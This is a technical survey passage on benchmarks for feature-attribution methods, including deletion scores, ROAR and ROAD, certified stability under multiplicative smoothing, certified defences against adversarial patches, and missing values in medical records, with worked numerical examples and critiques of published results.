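$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x,\{u_1,\dots,u_i\})\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x,\{u_{i+1},\dots,u_d\})\bigr).$$

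The deletion and insertion scores are each the area under a curve of the model's outputs. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, as in the tests of the learned Shapley values. Some benchmarks instead delete the least relevant features first, which produces the same masked inputs as insertion, but in reverse order.

### How a random ranking can win

Both scores rest on the assumption that the output falls because information was removed. The table uses invented probabilities to show what can happen when this assumption fails. The probabilities are for the correct class, which makes up 10% of all images. The good ranking deletes the object first and leaves one compact hole, while the random ranking deletes scattered squares. The robust network makes the best prediction that the remaining patches allow, but the ordinary network was trained only on whole photographs.

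| Share deleted | Robust network, good ranking | Robust network, random ranking | Ordinary network, good ranking | Ordinary network, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion score | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

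The random ranking scores much better on the ordinary network, because scattered black squares disrupt the network's predictions more than one hole does. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw this reversal in a real ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell more when they blacked out random patches than when they blacked out the most salient ones.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs classified 76.68% of complete photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on altered photographs classified 63.53% of them correctly. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had not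 been trained on such images.

Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), includes this retraining. It computes attribution scores for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food-101 (food photographs). They tested 18 attribution methods at all five percentages, both with the top pixels deleted and in a version that keeps them instead. This required 540 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each.

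The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent. The edge filter marks sharp changes in brightness and, like the random order, does not use the network. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

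| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% deleted | Food-101, top 90% deleted | ImageNet, top 90% deleted | ImageNet, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
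| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

When the top 90% of pixels were deleted, the gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random order on all three data sets. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of deletion, but in their own figures guided backpropagation beat the random order at 10% on Birdsnap and Food-101. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

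The results in the last column are almost the reverse. Only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels remains there, so a good ranking should keep accuracy high. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients beat the random order by about seven points, SmoothGrad-Squared only matches it, and VarGrad falls ten points below it. Hooker and colleagues set this version aside because it separated the methods less clearly, but a test that separates methods widely may still be measuring the wrong property.

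### Information that survives deletion

Retraining measures how well a new model can predict without the deleted features, whereas an explanation describes which features the original model uses. In the example with two duplicate features, a model with weights (1, 0) depends entirely on $x_1$, so an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first is right. But if ROAR deletes $x_1$, the retrained model learns to use $x_2$, its accuracy doesn't fall, and the correct explanation gets no credit.

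Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy of a redundant feature has been deleted, and that the retrained model is not the one being explained. They expect accuracy to drop sharply at some level of deletion if there are such copies. They also argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is plausible for a network that uses most of the available information, but the drop only proves that the pixels were informative to the retrained one.

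Their own validation experiment illustrates the gap. They generated 16 features according to

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise, and the vector $a$ is zero except in its first four entries. They then tested a deliberately wrong ranking that put the other 12 features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly and the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, it stayed level until deletion reached the four informative features.

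But the least-squares model in this experiment also uses the other 12 features. They contain the disturbance $\eta$, which obscures $z$ in the first four, so the model gives them non-zero weights to subtract it. Deleting them leaves the disturbance in the first four and makes the predictions worse. So although the ranking is wrong about which features carry the label, it is partly right about which features the model's predictions depend on.

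Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another way for information to survive deletion, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay until the end, although they can be highly informative. Suppose a network chooses between two birds, and a patch showing a hooked beak raises the raw score of "kite" by 1 and that of "eagle" by 2. If the raw scores were equal without the patch, adding it lowers the probability of "kite" from 50% to 27%. The beak therefore gets a negative attribution score for "kite", stays in the picture and helps the retrained network recognise the bird.

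When they ranked features by the size of the integrated-gradients score, ignoring its sign, and deleted the top 90%, the retrained model's accuracy was 6% lower than after random deletion. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that squaring the scores, which has the same effect on the ranking, made all three weak methods slightly better than random. The sign therefore explains much of the result that made ROAR famous, but not the much larger lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

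Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top features instead of deleting them. A method then only has to find enough evidence for the prediction, not every copy of it. To stay closer to the original model, they also propose retraining only its last layer, which takes about a hundredth of the computation with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. But the earlier layers still receive images unlike those they were trained on, so this version loses some of the protection retraining was meant to provide.

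### Masks that reveal the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) attribute many of the contradictions to the shape of the deleted region. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, which ROAR then deletes. The retrained network can still answer perfectly from the position of the hole, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

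They describe the leak in terms of mutual information. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term is the information the mask would add to what is already in the altered image. If all deleted pixels have one recognisable colour, the network can reconstruct the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask's shape.

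To estimate its size, they trained a small network on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. Jethani and colleagues had found the same kind of code in explanations from a selector trained together with a predictor, but here it appeared in ordinary attribution scores that nobody had trained to contain it.

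Their remedy makes deleted pixels hard to recognise by setting each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages form a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly.

The new replacement brought the different versions of the benchmark closer together. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, deleting the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, no better than chance, when a fixed colour replaced the deleted pixels, and 0.61 with the new replacement. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of deletion and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong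 and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). ROAD evaluated a method in 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

Agreement between two tests isn't reassuring if they share a mistake. ROAD replaces deleted pixels with values estimated from their surroundings, so it can restore information it was meant to delete. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between neighbouring pixels is 0.89. If an explanation marks isolated pixels, averaging their neighbours restores most of the information in each one, and the explanation scores poorly in both versions even if the network relied on exactly those pixels.

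### The advantage of a blurry map

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the layout of the deleted pixels alone can dominate the score. They ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species with two rankings that didn't depend on any network. One deleted random pixels, and the other deleted a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half the image deleted, the retrained network classified 71% of the birds correctly for random pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% deleted, the figures were 62% and 5%. Hooker and colleagues used scattered pixels as their random order, so "no better than random" meant no better than a baseline that deletes very little information. They also noted that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels.

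Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps before ranking the pixels, either with a Gaussian filter or by giving each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood. Neither step uses the network or the image, so blurring can't add information about how the network works. They compared plain and blurred maps in 81 cases, covering nine rankings, three data sets and three levels of deletion. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 cases and the neighbourhood maximum improved it in 74. For ROAD, which Rong and colleagues had designed to remove biases, the counts were 78 and 76. Some of the differences were small, and the comparisons overlap, but blurring clearly tended to improve the scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a hint of this effect, when smoothing the maps of its own method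 brought its ROAR results level with those of two methods that produce smooth maps.

A transformation can improve a ranking without adding information. Multiplying every score by −1, for example, turns the worst ranking into the best. Blurring could similarly make a noisy map more useful by bringing out a region that the noise had hidden. This weakens the argument from information. The random rectangles are better evidence because they contain no hidden region to bring out.

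Song and colleagues also give an example with two independent features in which the label equals $x_1$. One explanation correctly identifies which of the two features a given model uses, and the other always picks $x_1$. The second gives no information about the model, but it gets the better ROAR score because deleting $x_1$ always removes the information needed to predict the label. The first is more useful for discovering that a model relies on the wrong feature.

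### Eleven ways to delete a pixel

If the network isn't retrained, the benchmark's result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* compares eleven replacements on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50. They include fixed colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images that keep only some of the original frequencies. The ranking of the attribution methods by deletion score changed greatly between replacements, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

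Even in a linear model, the way features are deleted can change which one appears more important. Suppose the features are (4, 1) and the weights are (1, 3), so the output is 7. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output by 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first appears more important. Adding noise with a mean of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first feature and 1.5 for the second, so the second appears more important. In general, methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, such as integrated gradients, score better when features are replaced by zero, while the effect of added noise depends only on the weights.

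*Back to the Baseline* also claims that, with this noise, ranking by weight gives the lowest deletion score. The proof has the order backwards, because adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The instability doesn't depend on this mistake.

Insertion scores gave much steadier rankings on the ResNet, but about 80% of the score came from out-of-distribution images. The test begins with an image made entirely of the replacement, and the methods that most quickly restore something the network recognises score best. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but this didn't solve the problem either.

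None of the existing replacements both removed information well and kept the images familiar to the network. Filling the hole with realistic generated content doesn't remove the evidence if the network relies on the background. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, a generator replaces deleted snow with more snow. *Back to the Baseline* proposes optimising an image for each network until the inputs to its last layer are all zero. This achieved a better compromise, but the network's output for such an image depends only on the last layer's bias terms. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to make these match the overall class frequencies, so zero inputs to the last layer don't mean "unknown".

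Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, extend the comparison to sound recordings and electrical brain signals (EEG). Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, makes a copy of the input with small changes that increase the network's error, then replaces the selected features with their values from this copy. They compare it with replacing features by zeros and with ROAD-style interpolation, on nine data sets. The table shows which attribution method came out most faithful. "Absolute" means the ranking ignores the sign of the scores.

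| Type of input | Adversarial copy | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound, waveform | Absolute gradient | Absolute integrated gradients | Absolute integrated gradients |
| Sound, frequencies | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG, sensors | SmoothGrad-Squared | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| EEG, time | SmoothGrad-Squared | Absolute gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
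| EEG, frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

The adversarial copy gives a different winner from both alternatives in every row. The linear model suggests that this is because an adversarial change of fixed size $\varepsilon$ lowers the output by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, which favours methods that rank features by the size of the gradient. Four of the five winners for sound and EEG rank features this way. None of the five multiplies by the input, whereas integrated gradients, which does, won three of these rows when deleted features were replaced with zeros. Each benchmark thus tends to favour the method whose definition of importance resembles how the benchmark deletes features.

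Hsieh and colleagues defend their replacement with two checks. In one, they ranked features at random and found that the curves for deleting from the top and from the bottom lay closer together than with the alternative replacements. But this check mostly measures noise, because the first ten features of a random order are as random as the last ten. The two curves should therefore agree on average for any replacement, even one that makes every image look like a maze.

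They also found that the rankings from the two orders of deletion agreed with each other best when using the adversarial copy in 30 of 48 configurations, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. They acknowledge that consistent rankings can still be biased, and that the results may depend on how robust the model is. A network trained to resist small changes would respond much less to such a copy.

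### Benchmarks on a model that can handle deletion

If a model gives the conditional prediction for every subset of features, a deletion curve measures only the effect of losing evidence. The choice of replacement then matters little, as long as the model treats it as missing. Covert, Kim and Lee found that zeroing patches worked about as well as masking attention once their vision transformers had been fine-tuned on partial images. In Jain and colleagues' deletion test, an ordinary ResNet's own explanation did no better than random patches, but it ranked first after masked training. A score no better than random can therefore reflect how the network responds to missing patches rather than the quality of the explanation.

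Using a transformer does not by itself make the rankings stable. *Back to the Baseline* repeated its comparison on a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. The deletion rankings were as unstable as for the ResNet, and the insertion rankings were slightly less stable than before. The test replaced pixels instead of dropping tokens, and the network had no special training to handle the replacements.

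*F-Fidelity* (2024) turns this observation into a benchmark. As Hsieh and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes the model on random masks chosen independently of the explanations, and so avoids both unfamiliar inputs and training on masks that reveal the class. This is close to the masked training that Madsen and colleagues used for text. It needs one fine-tuned model, while ROAR needs a new one for every explanation method and deletion level.

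*F-Fidelity* tests its metric by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, so that the correct ranking of the versions is known. It reports that the metric recovers this ranking better than existing metrics do on images, time series and text. The design is sensible, but noise also breaks a map into scattered pixels, so a metric that merely favours compact regions would rank the versions correctly too. The result therefore supports the claim that the metric detects noise, but does not establish whether it can fairly compare methods that produce blurry maps with methods that produce sharp ones.

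Missing-feature robustness doesn't remove every bias from these benchmarks. Even a perfect model loses more information when one large region is deleted than when scattered pixels are, because the neighbours of a scattered pixel carry much of the same information. Robustness would reduce the advantage of blurry maps only if part of that advantage came from the network's failures on missing inputs, and nobody has measured how large that part is. Duplicate features also remain a problem, since deleting one of them leaves the output unchanged. If the benchmark fine-tunes the model first, its scores apply to explanations of the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different features from the model in use.

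Researchers can easily measure the dependence on the model before comparing any explanations. They can delete random features and compare the model's accuracy with that of a network trained for the same level of deletion. For Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50, the gap was 63 points when 90% of the pixels were deleted, more than the 60 points between the best and worst rankings in their ImageNet results above.

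## Classifiers with proofs of stability when features are removed

Deletion benchmarks test a network on a small share of its possible masked inputs, and restoring one patch can change the predicted label. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give the example of a photograph that a vision transformer labelled "goldfish". The label stayed the same when they kept only the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores, but it changed to "axolotl" when they put back a single patch.

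They call an explanation stable if adding further features to it never changes the predicted class. Their images have 64 patches, so an explanation of 16 patches leaves 48 others, which form about 280 trillion subsets, too many to check one by one. They therefore built a classifier for which a short proof replaces this search, as long as the number of added patches is small.

A stable explanation can be incorrect. Xue and colleagues point out that an explanation containing every feature is trivially stable, because there is nothing left to add. A short explanation can also be stable but name the wrong feature. For example, the model with two duplicate features outputs $x_1$ when it is present and $x_2$ only when $x_1$ is missing. The explanation "$x_2$" is stable because adding $x_1$ leaves the output unchanged, but the model uses only $x_1$ when both features are present.

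### Averaging over random masks

Multiplicative smoothing hides random parts of an input, classifies many such copies and averages the outputs. Let $f$ be any classifier that outputs probabilities, $m$ the explainer's mask, and $s$ a random mask that keeps each feature with probability $q$. The smoothed classifier is

$$\bar f(x,m)=E_s\bigl[f(x\odot m\odot s)\bigr],$$

so a feature reaches $f$ only if both masks keep it.

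Now take two explainer's masks, $m$ and $m'$, that differ in $r$ features, and combine each with the same random mask. If the random mask hides all $r$ features, $f$ receives the same input twice and gives the same output. The outputs can differ only if the random mask keeps at least one of the $r$ features, which happens with probability at most $rq$. Even then, the probability of a class can change by at most 1. For every class $y$, therefore,

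$$\bigl|\bar f_y(x,m)-\bar f_y(x,m')\bigr|\le rq.$$

In the worst case, changing $r$ features makes the leading class lose $rq$ and the runner-up gain $rq$, so the prediction cannot change as long as $2rq$ is smaller than the lead. With a lead of 0.6 and $q=1/8$, changing two features reduces the lead by at most 0.5, so the prediction holds. Changing three could reduce it by 0.75, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed. Since no lead exceeds 1, the guarantee cannot cover more than $1/(2q)$ features, which is four at $q=1/8$ and one at $q=1/2$.

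The proof doesn't require the random mask to keep or drop each feature independently, and Xue and colleagues use this freedom to compute the average exactly. They assign each patch at random to one of 64 slots arranged in a circle, and the mask keeps the patches in a window of eight neighbouring slots. Moving the window around the circle gives 64 masks, and each patch is kept by exactly eight of them. The exact average then takes 64 classifications, whereas independent masks would need $2^{64}$.

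### Predicting from an eighth of the image

At $q=1/8$, the base classifier $f$ receives about eight of the 64 patches in a complete photograph. If the explainer has already reduced the photograph to 16 patches, about two remain. A classifier that can't recognise anything from so few patches gives scattered answers, so the lead is small and the proof covers no changes. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the base classifier has missing-feature robustness. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate classifier on masked inputs for each value of $q$.

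But the proof holds for any classifier, including a useless one. Suppose a network labels every heavily masked photograph "maze". The smoothed version classifies even complete photographs from masked copies, so it predicts "maze" for every photograph, with a lead of 1. Every explanation then preserves the original prediction and is stable, but the prediction is wrong for every photograph that doesn't show a maze.

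Overconfidence can also extend the guarantee to more features. If $f$ correctly gives one class 70% and the other 30% on every masked copy, the lead is 0.4 and the guarantee at $q=1/8$ covers one feature. Rounding each output to 100% and 0% adds no information, but it raises the lead to 1, and the guarantee then covers three features.

Xue and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ResNet-50 and the language network RoBERTa. Accuracy fell as $q$ decreased, most sharply for ResNet-50. Xue and colleagues describe the drop as small, but Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later wrote in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that strong smoothing significantly degrades accuracy.

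The proven radii, meaning the number of features that can be added safely, were small. DebugML, the research group's blog, reports a result in its post *multiplicative smoothing* for the vision transformer on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with the top quarter of SHAP scores as the explanation. At $q=1/8$, about 20% of the explanations preserved the original class and were stable to a radius of at least 1% of the image. The post gives this radius as about 1,500 features, counting individual pixel values. But the masks hide whole patches, and each of the 64 patches is 1.6% of the image, so a 1% radius is less than one patch. It requires a lead of 0.16, whereas a guarantee for one added patch requires a lead above 0.25. Therefore at most a fifth of the explanations, and probably fewer, had a proof that covered even one patch.

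The radii were larger for removing unimportant patches from a complete photograph, because the base classifier then receives more of the image. Xue and colleagues also searched 250 photographs for changes that would alter the class. The explanations often withstood changes to as much as half the image, so the proofs are probably very conservative. However, a failed search doesn't show that no such change exists.

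### Stability with high probability

Jin and colleagues replace the proof with random sampling. Their stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the predicted class unchanged. To estimate it, they draw $N$ of these additions at random and count how often the class stays the same. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

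$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, 150 samples are enough, whatever the radius or the number of features. The method works with any classifier, without loss of accuracy. It also gives informative results when 100 of 196 patches are added, far more than multiplicative smoothing can handle.

In exchange, it gives no worst-case guarantee. Suppose an explanation contains 49 of 196 patches, and exactly one of the other 147 would change the class if added. The explanation is then not stable even for a single added patch. But 147 of the 148 possible additions, counting the option of adding nothing, leave the class unchanged, so the stability rate is 99.3%. There is a 36% chance that 150 random draws all miss the harmful patch, which would make the estimate 100%.

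Jin and colleagues say that such a perfect result certifies "hard stability", their term for the property that Xue and colleagues proved. But their theorem supports only the weaker claim that, with high confidence, few of the possible additions change the class. They acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough when the stakes are high. The stability rate is a reasonable summary if the extra features are added more or less at random, but not if someone can choose them to mislead the model.

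They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. For the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP explanations were more stable than gradient-based ones, and all of them were more stable than random sets of patches. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa. Another post by the group, DebugML's *soft stability*, describes the guarantees as orders of magnitude greater than existing ones. The radii are much larger, but a high stability rate at a large radius is a different kind of claim from a proof of stability at a small one.

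Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with $q$ of at least one half, generally raised the stability rate, especially for ResNets. To explain this, they split the model's output into the contributions of sets of features. In the flu example, the output starts at 0.10, fever adds 0.30, cough adds 0.20, and having both adds another 0.20. Random masking multiplies the contribution of a set of $k$ features by $q^k$, because all $k$ have to survive. At $q=1/2$, the output for a patient with both symptoms is therefore

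$$0.10+0.15+0.10+0.05=0.40$$

instead of 0.80. Adding a feature now causes a smaller jump, which makes a change of class less likely.

A theorem shows that smoothing improves the lower bound on the stability rate from $1-Q/\gamma$ to $1-qQ/\gamma$, where $Q$ measures the size of the contributions and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary. The theorem treats $\gamma$ as fixed, but smoothing changes it too. With a cutoff of 0.50, smoothing moves the flu patient from 0.30 above the boundary to 0.10 below it, which changes the diagnosis.

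The proof in the May 2025 version also wrongly omits sets that combine a feature of the explanation with an added one. Adding cough to fever raises the flu probability by 0.40, but the formula in the proof gives only 0.20. Including the missing sets in $Q$ fixes the proof and leaves the factor $q$ unchanged.

### How far attribution scores can move

The guarantees so far concern the predicted class. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) instead bounds how much the attribution scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. It assumes that moving the input by a distance $\delta$ changes the model's output by at most $L\delta$, where $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant.

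Suppose a fixed value replaces each hidden feature. The hidden features are then the same before and after the change, so the masked inputs move by at most $\delta$ and each $v(S)$ changes by at most $L\delta$. Each difference $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ then changes by at most $2L\delta$, and so does their average, the Shapley value. For $d$ features together, the vector of scores moves by at most

$$2\sqrt d\,L\,\delta.$$

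The same limit applies to leave-one-out scores, and to replacement values taken from other examples regardless of the visible features. With conditional averages, a small change in the visible features can also change which hidden values are plausible. Lin and colleagues add a term for this, where $B$ is the largest possible output size and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the hidden features changes.

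| How features are removed | Constant for a change in the input | Where a difference between two models matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, or values from other examples | $L$ | At any input |
| Conditional average | $L+2BM$ | Only at realistic inputs |

The last column covers the change in scores when one model replaces another. If the two models' outputs differ by at most $\eta$ on the relevant inputs, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\sqrt d\,\eta$. Conditional removal thus has a weaker guarantee when the input changes but a stronger one when the model changes.

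Lin and colleagues tested both results on synthetic data with four features, the first two of which were identical. Two logistic regression models had the weights (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1), so they gave the same output for every realistic input. Their conditional Shapley values were almost identical, but their scores under the other removal methods could differ greatly. This advantage shrank as the first two features became less similar. When the input changed instead of the model, the conditional scores changed more than the others. The theoretical bound on that change has no practical use in this case, because $M$ is infinite for exact copies and so the bound is too.

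Lin and colleagues tested the effect of smoothness in real networks by training them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. As predicted, networks trained with more weight decay on wine-quality data and three image collections had Shapley values that changed less under small random changes to the input. Accuracy barely changed, except in ResNet-50, where strong weight decay reduced it.

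The scoring rule also affects robustness. If errors in the outputs $v(S)$ vary from subset to subset, leave-one-out can amplify them most, since every score depends on the same output for the complete input. For 11 features, the largest possible amplification is 3.46 for leave-one-out, 0.43 for the Shapley value, and 0.04 for the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets with equal weight. However, Lin and colleagues note that a rule that gives every feature a score of zero is perfectly robust but meaningless.

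They therefore also checked that the scores change when they should, by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. On the wine data, removal-based scores lost their resemblance to the originals faster than integrated gradients did. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which only limits how much scores can change.

### Counting votes against a corrupted patch

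An attacker who puts a sticker on an object can fill a small region of the photograph with any pattern. Certified defences use masking to prove that no such pattern can change the prediction. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method by Levine and Feizi that classifies an image many times, each time from a narrow vertical strip with everything else masked. An ImageNet photograph 224 pixels wide has 224 strips, counting those that wrap around the edge. The classifier's output on each strip counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

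A 32×32-pixel sticker, which covers 2% of the image, can touch at most $32+19-1=50$ of the 19-pixel-wide strips. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. A result of 170 to 54 is certified because the lead is 116, while 160 to 64 is not because the lead is only 96. The argument is the same as for multiplicative smoothing, with $rq$ replaced by 50/224, the share of strips that the sticker can touch.

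A strip contains only 8.5% of the image, so this proof also depends on a classifier that can predict from a small part of an image. Salman and colleagues trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on such strips. In the table, certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the method classifies correctly and for which it proves that no sticker covering 2% of the image can change the answer.

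| Classifier | Accuracy without a sticker | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, strips of 37 pixels | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

The transformers did better than convolutional networks of similar size, and were faster because they could drop the tokens of the masked patches. An ordinary, undefended ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.1%, so the loss of accuracy from certification had become fairly small for the larger transformer. Wider strips raised the accuracy on clean images without lowering certified accuracy, even though a sticker can touch more of them. The extra information in each strip evidently made up for the larger lead that the proof requires.

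Unlike the stability of an explanation, certified accuracy requires the prediction to be correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on the right part of the image. If snow fills the background of a wolf photograph, almost every strip may contain enough snow to produce a vote for "wolf". The prediction would then be correct and certified, because a small sticker can't cover all the snow.

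Newer defences hide one region and keep the rest. In one scheme, the defender chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the sticker is, at least one mask, $A$, covers it completely. If the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, it also labels the attacked photograph correctly under $A$, and adding a second mask doesn't change that label. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding $A$ hides the sticker and corrects the label. The defender can therefore look for a mask whose label stays the same whichever second mask is added, and that label must be correct. Some multi-sensor systems also hide a suspect input, but without such a proof.

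These masks leave most of the image visible, so the classifier's task is easier than with narrow strips. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that masking has overtaken voting for certifying the top prediction. For a vision transformer, *CertMask* (2025) reports accuracy of 84.5% on clean images and 75.5% against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 82.4% and 64.9% for the best earlier transformer-based defence. Hiding more of the image still lowers robust accuracy, which fell from 68.5% to 54.3% with a ResNet as the mask size grew from 56 to 120.

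A deployed system may receive a photograph that already contains a sticker, with no clean copy to check. If the system uses voting, the sticker may have changed enough votes that a correct prediction no longer has the lead needed for certification. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification for such images. It uses a vision transformer and compares its method with PatchCURE, which relies on masking, and a voting defence from CrossCert, describing both as the state of the art.

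## Patient records with missing values

A patient's record usually has values missing from the start, whereas certified defences begin with a complete photograph and choose which parts to hide. A hospital's model has to predict from the values that are present, and which ones are missing can itself be evidence about the patient.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by what affects the probability that a value is missing. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the standard definitions; the clinical examples here are invented. Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability depends on none of the data, recorded or not, as when a technician drops a tray of blood samples. They are missing at random (MAR) if the probability depends only on recorded data. For example, doctors may measure troponin mostly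 in patients with chest pain, which every record marks as present or absent. Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability depends on the missing values themselves, as when heavy drinkers leave a question about alcohol blank.

Little's test tests for departures from data missing completely at random (MCAR). We cannot tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR), because the difference depends on the unrecorded values.

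A missing value helps predict the outcome only if its absence carries information that the recorded values don't. In the troponin example, the gap adds no information if chest pain is already an input to the model. But if doctors also order the test for patients who look pale, and nobody records the paleness, a missing troponin value is a sign that the patient looked well.

### How models handle gaps

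The most common approach is imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate before the model receives the record. The estimate can be as simple as the column's average. A more elaborate method, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), predicts each incomplete column in turn from the others and produces several completed versions of the data.

Another option is to add an indicator column for each feature, which is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise. This doubles the number of columns from $d$ to $2d$. If a missing value in one feature can also change the effect of every other feature, the total rises to $d(d-1)+2d$, which is 1,482 columns for 38 features.

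Decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in. Each branching point tests a condition, such as whether troponin is above some level, and the tree learns a default branch for patients without a value. XGBoost works this way, although its built-in handling of missing values made missingness bias worse on two of the medical tables tested by Sridhar and colleagues. Some trees can also branch on whether the value is missing. Neural networks can receive the mask as an input, as in masked training, or use a design made for incomplete records.

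### Which methods can predict optimally

In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) analyse imputation followed by an ordinary model. With squared error, the best possible prediction is

$$E[Y\mid X_{\text{obs}},\,M],$$

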